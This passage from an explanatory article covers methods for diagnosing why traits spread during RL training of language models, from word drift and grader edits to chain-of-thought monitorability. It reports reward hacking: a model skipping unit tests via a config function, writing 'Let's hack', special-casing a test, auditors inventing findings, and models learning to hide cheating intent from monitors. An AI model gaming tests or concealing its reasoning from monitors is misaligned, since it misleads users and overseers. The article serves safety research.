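| Dependence on the input | Templates that would fit any task | Reasoning that is specific to the task but wrong |
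| Legibility to another model | Skipped steps and private notation | Odd text that the reading model can ignore |
| Word counts against an earlier checkpoint | Words that become more common, such as "goblin" | Words that change meaning; habits the earlier checkpoint already had |

Comparing two measures can narrow down the fault. If entropy holds steady while the output depends less on the input, the agent is probably writing templates. *RAGEN-2* estimates this dependence with a matching test. If repetition rises while the reward stays level, the grader is probably not penalizing the repetition.

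Averages over all tasks can hide a severe problem in a few of them. Suppose a model trains in 50 environments with the same number of episodes each, and its reasoning becomes unreadable in 80% of the episodes in one environment. The overall rate of unreadable reasoning is then only 1.6%. Claude Mythos 5's illegible reasoning was concentrated in a few environments, so developers need separate figures for each environment.

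Detecting a change in how often a rare word appears takes a lot of data. If a word rises from 1 in 10,000 responses to 2 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 responses from each checkpoint will contain it about once before and twice after, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 200,000 responses from each, the expected counts are 20 and 40, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. That would be convincing for a single word chosen in advance. But a difference this large arises by chance for roughly 1% of words, so a search through 50,000 words would produce around 500 false alarms. Counting the candidates again in a fresh sample addresses this problem. OpenAI avoided it with "goblin" because someone had already suggested the word, but suggestions only cover what people have happened to notice.

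### Does the grader favour the feature itself?

A 1982 experiment on the long-tailed widowbird, an African species, shows how to test whether a trait is itself rewarded or only accompanies something that is. Long-tailed males might succeed with females because of their tails or because they are fitter in other ways. The biologist Andersson trimmed the tail feathers of some males and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success, so the tail itself was attracting females. The males with shortened tails held their territories for just as long, so the extra length apparently didn't help with that. Soubki and colleagues describe the experiment as an analogy for RL, with the reward in place of the females' choice.

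The equivalent test for goblins is to replace only that word in an output and have the grader score both versions. OpenAI does not report doing this.

Replacing even one word may also change other qualities of an output, such as how colourful it is. Suppose an output scores 0.70, and changing "a goblin in the config file" to "an error in the config file" lowers its score to 0.62. If removing an equally colourful metaphor with no creature in it lowers the score by 0.07, only about 0.01 of the drop is specific to goblins, and the rest comes from making the writing less colourful. Clumsy edits can also lower a score by themselves. Adding goblins to outputs that had none is a useful check, because clumsiness would lower the score while a preference for goblins would raise it.

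Soubki and colleagues built a control of this kind into their arithmetic experiment, which measured how much wrong hints swayed a model. A model that answers D when the hint is D may have followed the hint, or it may have made a mistake that happens to lead to D. So they asked each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. If the model answered D in 12% of responses when the hint was D, and in 7% when the hint was another wrong option, the hint would account for 5 of the 12 percentage points.

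If an edit leaves the score unchanged, the feature can still spread by accompanying something else that the grader rewards, or by chance.

### Does the text help with the task?

To test whether a stray sentence is useful, a researcher can stop a rollout just after it, let the policy continue many times with the sentence kept and many times with it deleted, and compare the success rates. If both rates are near 50%, a 5-point difference reaches two standard errors at about 800 continuations of each kind, so a few dozen are too few to detect a modest benefit.

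A drop in success after deleting text doesn't prove that the text carried useful reasoning, because the policy may do badly after any unfamiliar text. That was a possible explanation when the loan-approval model had to answer without its usual analysis. The deleted text may also have been useful even if success doesn't drop, since the policy may write the same idea again a few lines later. Paraphrasing the text instead of deleting it avoids some of these problems, but a capable paraphrasing model may repair a muddled argument, and the policy would then succeed more often than it could with its own reasoning.

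Another option is to swap text between two versions of an agent. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) had a trained search agent and its untrained starting version write a single rollout together. Each controlled some of four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran tested all $2^4 = 16$ ways to divide the roles, using live searches.

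The method divides the improvement among the roles with *Shapley values*. A role's Shapley value is the gain from handing it to the trained agent, averaged over every order in which the roles could change hands. Take an invented example with only two roles, reasoning and answering:

| Who reasons | Who answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 20% |
| Trained | Untrained | 24% |
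| Untrained | Trained | 36% |
| Trained | Trained | 50% |

Trained reasoning adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after trained answering, so its value is the average, 9 points. Trained answering adds 16 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its value is 21. The two values sum to the full gain of 30 points.

In the real experiments, RL improved the agents' accuracy by up to 32 points, but query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, less of the gain came from reasoning and more from extracting the answer. Smaller base models depended on trained reasoning and trained decisions working together.

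If RL had made one of these agents write strange queries, this would be a reason to doubt that the strangeness explained much of its success. The method can't show whether a single phrase helps, though, because a role that contributes a lot may still contain plenty of useless text. A trained agent may also struggle to continue from an untrained agent's reasoning, which it would not normally see.

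### Does a different grader change the behaviour?

Another approach is to train again with a different reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward several times while training an auditor, a language model that questions another model to find hidden bad behaviour. One reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were. Another gave a pass or fail on models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. The auditors exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions they had not established.

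Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, a method that was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them during training to keep false alarms rare. When half of the training used such models, an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The Haiku auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms.

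The invented findings therefore depended on the reward, but not every change after a switch to a new grader shows what the old one rewarded. The realism of the auditor's investigations also rose during the successful run, from 4.6 to 14.0, although it wasn't rewarded separately. A new grader changes which rollouts succeed, and any habit common in those rollouts can then spread.

Runs with the same reward can also end with very different habits by chance, as in the sentence-phrasing experiment by Clark and colleagues, so researchers need to run several random seeds for each grader.

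A habit can also outlast its cause, as the goblins outlasted the Nerdy personality. A new grader that neither rewards nor penalizes the habit won't bring its frequency back down, so the fairest comparison starts both runs from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared.

### Which pressure made the trait more common?

Repeating a frontier training run for each part of the reward would be very expensive, and calculating each part's contribution from a single run would be cheaper. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), the framework mentioned earlier for measuring training pressures. It is mainly meant to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address them. The team says it verified the framework across RL pipelines, and hopes measurements will give researchers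 common ground in a debate that still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

A simpler calculation, which is not TSD's own formula, shows how such an attribution can work. It starts from the Price equation described earlier, in which the change in a trait's share is the covariance between the trait, $s$, and the factor $\omega$ by which an update multiplies each output's probability. Suppose a small update multiplies each output's probability by roughly $1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance then becomes

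$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, s)$$

If the advantage is a sum of parts, such as one for correctness, one for style and one for the KL penalty, the covariance splits into the same parts:

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{correct}}, s) + \mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{style}}, s) + \mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{KL}}, s)\big]$$

Each part of the advantage averages zero over all outputs, so each covariance equals the trait's share of outputs multiplied by the average advantage of the outputs that have it. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a certain word:

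| Part of the reward | Average advantage of outputs with the word | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.05 | −0.0010 |
| Style grader | +0.30 | +0.0060 |
| KL penalty | −0.02 | −0.0004 |
| Total | +0.23 | +0.0046 |

With $\eta = 0.1$, one update raises the word's share from 2% to 2.046%. The style grader causes the whole increase, while correctness and the KL penalty slightly slow it. Raising $\beta$ a little would therefore do much less than fixing the style grader.

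The calculation treats each output separately, whereas real updates change weights that all outputs share. If the word's actual share rose by several times the calculated amount, gradient interference, sampling noise or clipping could explain the rest, but the calculation can't show which. It also measures only correlation, so researchers would still have to edit the outputs and score them again to learn whether the style grader rewards the word itself.

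Some measures add a complication, because their value for the same text can change during training. A word count can't do this, since a text with two goblins always has two. A measure based on the model's internal activations can, because an update may change how the model represents a concept. Soubki and colleagues include this in the full version of the equation:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

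Here $\Delta s$ is the change in an output's score when the updated model processes the same text. They kept this term at zero by measuring activations at one layer of the network and training only the layers after it. The estimate of dependence on the input has a similar problem because it uses the policy's own probabilities. It can fall because the agent writes more generic text or because the policy assigns different probabilities to the same text. Scoring one saved set of texts with both checkpoints would separate the two causes.

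The direction in which a trait will change may also be predictable before training begins. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) uses only the pre-RL model to calculate whether its responses will at first become longer or shorter. The prediction was correct in all three settings tested, though random guessing would achieve this one time in eight. Length is also easier to predict than the use of a rare word, because every response has a length. Predicting how GPT-5.1's training would affect its use of "goblin" would have required someone to think of checking that word first.

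### Does the reasoning state an aim?

None of the tests so far shows whether an agent was trying to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the most direct evidence is a statement of that intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such statements are common. The company was training a reasoning model of the same class as its o1 and o3-mini. The model received partly written code and had to make it pass all the unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works).

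In one rollout, the model reasoned that it could skip all the tests by defining a certain function, then added it to the project's configuration file. In other rollouts, it wrote "Let's hack". Two such exploits spread to nearly all of the training environments before the team noticed them. The rate of cheating fell sharply after the team fixed the bugs that made them possible.

OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor an agent for cheating. One version of the monitor read only the agent's actions, and another also read its reasoning. The second version caught far more cheating and missed very little that the first caught. The gap could widen as agents write more code, since a deliberate bug in 10,000 lines is hard to spot unless the agent's reasoning mentions it.

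In a forum comment, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research writes that models in agentic coding environments can be seen reasoning about, and searching for, a literal "grader". He adds that they seem to reason about what a likely grader would be, rather than divide the world strictly into graded and ungraded environments.

An agent can mention a grader without gaming it. An agent that writes "the tests will probably include an empty list, so I should handle that" is thinking about the tests and doing the task properly. Its reasoning is evidence of gaming only when it chooses something that would pass the tests but fail the user. Reasoning that never mentions the grader is also only weak evidence that the agent isn't gaming, because a policy can learn a habit that earns reward without ever reasoning about the reward.

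Penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that intent while it continues to cheat.

### How well monitors can read reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour. It measures how well monitors can do this from the agent's reasoning, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Some evaluations change the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the agent took. The rest ask the monitor to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the code cheats.

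One of the scores is g-mean², which multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, while one that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was generally good, but it was very low on Scruples, an evaluation that tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", helped the monitor, but mainly when the monitor could also read the reasoning behind the agent's reply.

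OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its frontier RL runs and found that it rose in the early steps and did not decline materially afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that outcome-based RL quickly makes reasoning useless to a monitor. OpenAI says that two runs can't rule out a decline at much larger scales, and it lists drift from noisy gradients as a possible cause. Averages over 24 environments might also miss a fault confined to a few tasks, like the one in Mythos 5.

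The study included o3, so odd vocabulary doesn't necessarily make a model opaque. A monitor doesn't have to understand "overshadow parted illusions" if the rest of the passage is about failing a test on purpose.

### Why drift weakens the evidence

Drift can make a monitor miss deliberate gaming or flag innocent text. The monitor may miss an agent's plan to skip the tests if the agent writes in private notation, and it may flag reasoning about something harmless if the agent uses "cunning" or "Redwood" in an unusual sense.

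We can put numbers on the damage with an invented example. Suppose 20% of rollouts cheat, and the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Drift then reduces the share it catches to 30% and raises the false alarms to 10%:

| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged rollout cheats | 95% | 43% |
| Chance that an unflagged rollout cheats | 5% | 16% |
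| g-mean² | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Before the drift, a flag was close to proof of cheating. Afterwards, most flags are wrong, and a clean result is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't cheat. The agent cheats exactly as often as before, but the share of flagged rollouts in this example falls from about 17% to 14%, so a team that only counted flags might think the agent's behaviour had improved.

A model might also obscure its reasoning on purpose, but current models seem poor at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, often while noting in their reasoning that they were failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring the reasoning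 raised compliance only slightly.

Models' low scores on tests of controlling their reasoning text make plain statements of intent more believable, and make deliberate concealment a less likely explanation of strange text. Low control doesn't protect against drift, which requires no control over the text. The score of one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model fell more than tenfold during RL on mathematics. That could mean that RL makes reasoning harder for a model to disguise, but the training may also have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions of any kind. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why these scores are low. Obeying a rule about lowercase letters is also only an indirect measure of the ability to hide a plan.

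### Goblins, empty calls and a faked test

The tests give different patterns of results for the goblins, the empty tool calls and special-casing a unit test. The first two come from the training runs described earlier. To illustrate special-casing, suppose an agent has to write a function that finds the prime factors of a number, and the only unit test uses the input 12. The agent special-cases the test by writing a function that returns 2, 2 and 3 for 12 and does nothing for other numbers.

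| Test | Goblins | Empty tool calls | Special-cased unit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the grader score it higher? | Usually, in matched comparisons | Perhaps for some tasks early on; not in the end | Yes |
| Does it help with the real task? | Probably not | No | No |
| Does another grader change it? | Probably, but the habit can persist | Unknown | Yes, if the grader adds new inputs |
| Does the reasoning state an aim? | No reported sign | No reported sign | Often, in similar cases |

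The goblins were rewarded, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to please a grader when it wrote about them.

Empty tool calls are harder to classify. They did not help the fully collapsed agent, but earlier they might have passed the check on tasks that required no tool. Scoring an empty turn on each of those tasks would show whether the grader had ever rewarded it. If it never had, gaming would be a poor explanation, and the amplified control tokens would be a better one to investigate.

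The special-cased test shows why task success needs a separate measure. Trying the function on 15 and 28 shows that it never worked, but deleting the special case lowers the agent's score from 1 to 0, which might suggest that the code was useful. Gaming would be expected to produce this pattern, though a confused agent could also write the same code as an unfinished first attempt. A line in the reasoning such as "the test only checks 12" would be strong evidence of gaming. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model cards of recent frontier models report such cheating.

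Whether training rewarded a behaviour and whether the behaviour was aimed at the score are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Aimed at the score | Not aimed at the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Special-casing a unit test | Goblins |
| Not rewarded | An attempt to cheat that fails | Empty tool calls in the collapsed agent |

An agent that tries to skip the tests after the developers have fixed the bug that made this possible earns no reward, but it is still trying to cheat. Researchers who looked only at rewards would miss the attempt. They might also count the goblins as gaming, although the model showed no sign of producing them to raise its score.

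An agent's behaviour can be evidence of gaming even if the agent never states an aim. The boat-racing agent from 2016 wrote no reasoning, but its circling made sense only as a way of collecting points. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the term "motivation" to predict a model's behaviour, without making any claim about its internal mechanism, so even the rule that code should close every bracket it opens can count as a motivation.

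A researcher could test for deliberate gaming without relying on readable reasoning by telling a trained model, without training it further, that the grader for this task has changed. A model that is aiming at the score should adapt, for example by no longer special-casing 12 when told that hidden tests will use other numbers. A mere habit should change much less, although a model may also drop a habit simply because the prompt mentions it. If a model keeps mentioning goblins, a researcher could say that the grader deducts points for mentions of animals, and compare the effect with that of a plain user request to leave animals out. If the model obeyed both equally, it would be following instructions. A much larger response to the grader would suggest that it was aiming at the score.

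The balance between habits and score-seeking may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning that seeks reward with behaviour that earns reward without considering it. In that model, reward-seeking can win out even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. One plausible reason is that a fondness for goblins earns reward only from a grader that favours playful writing, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment.
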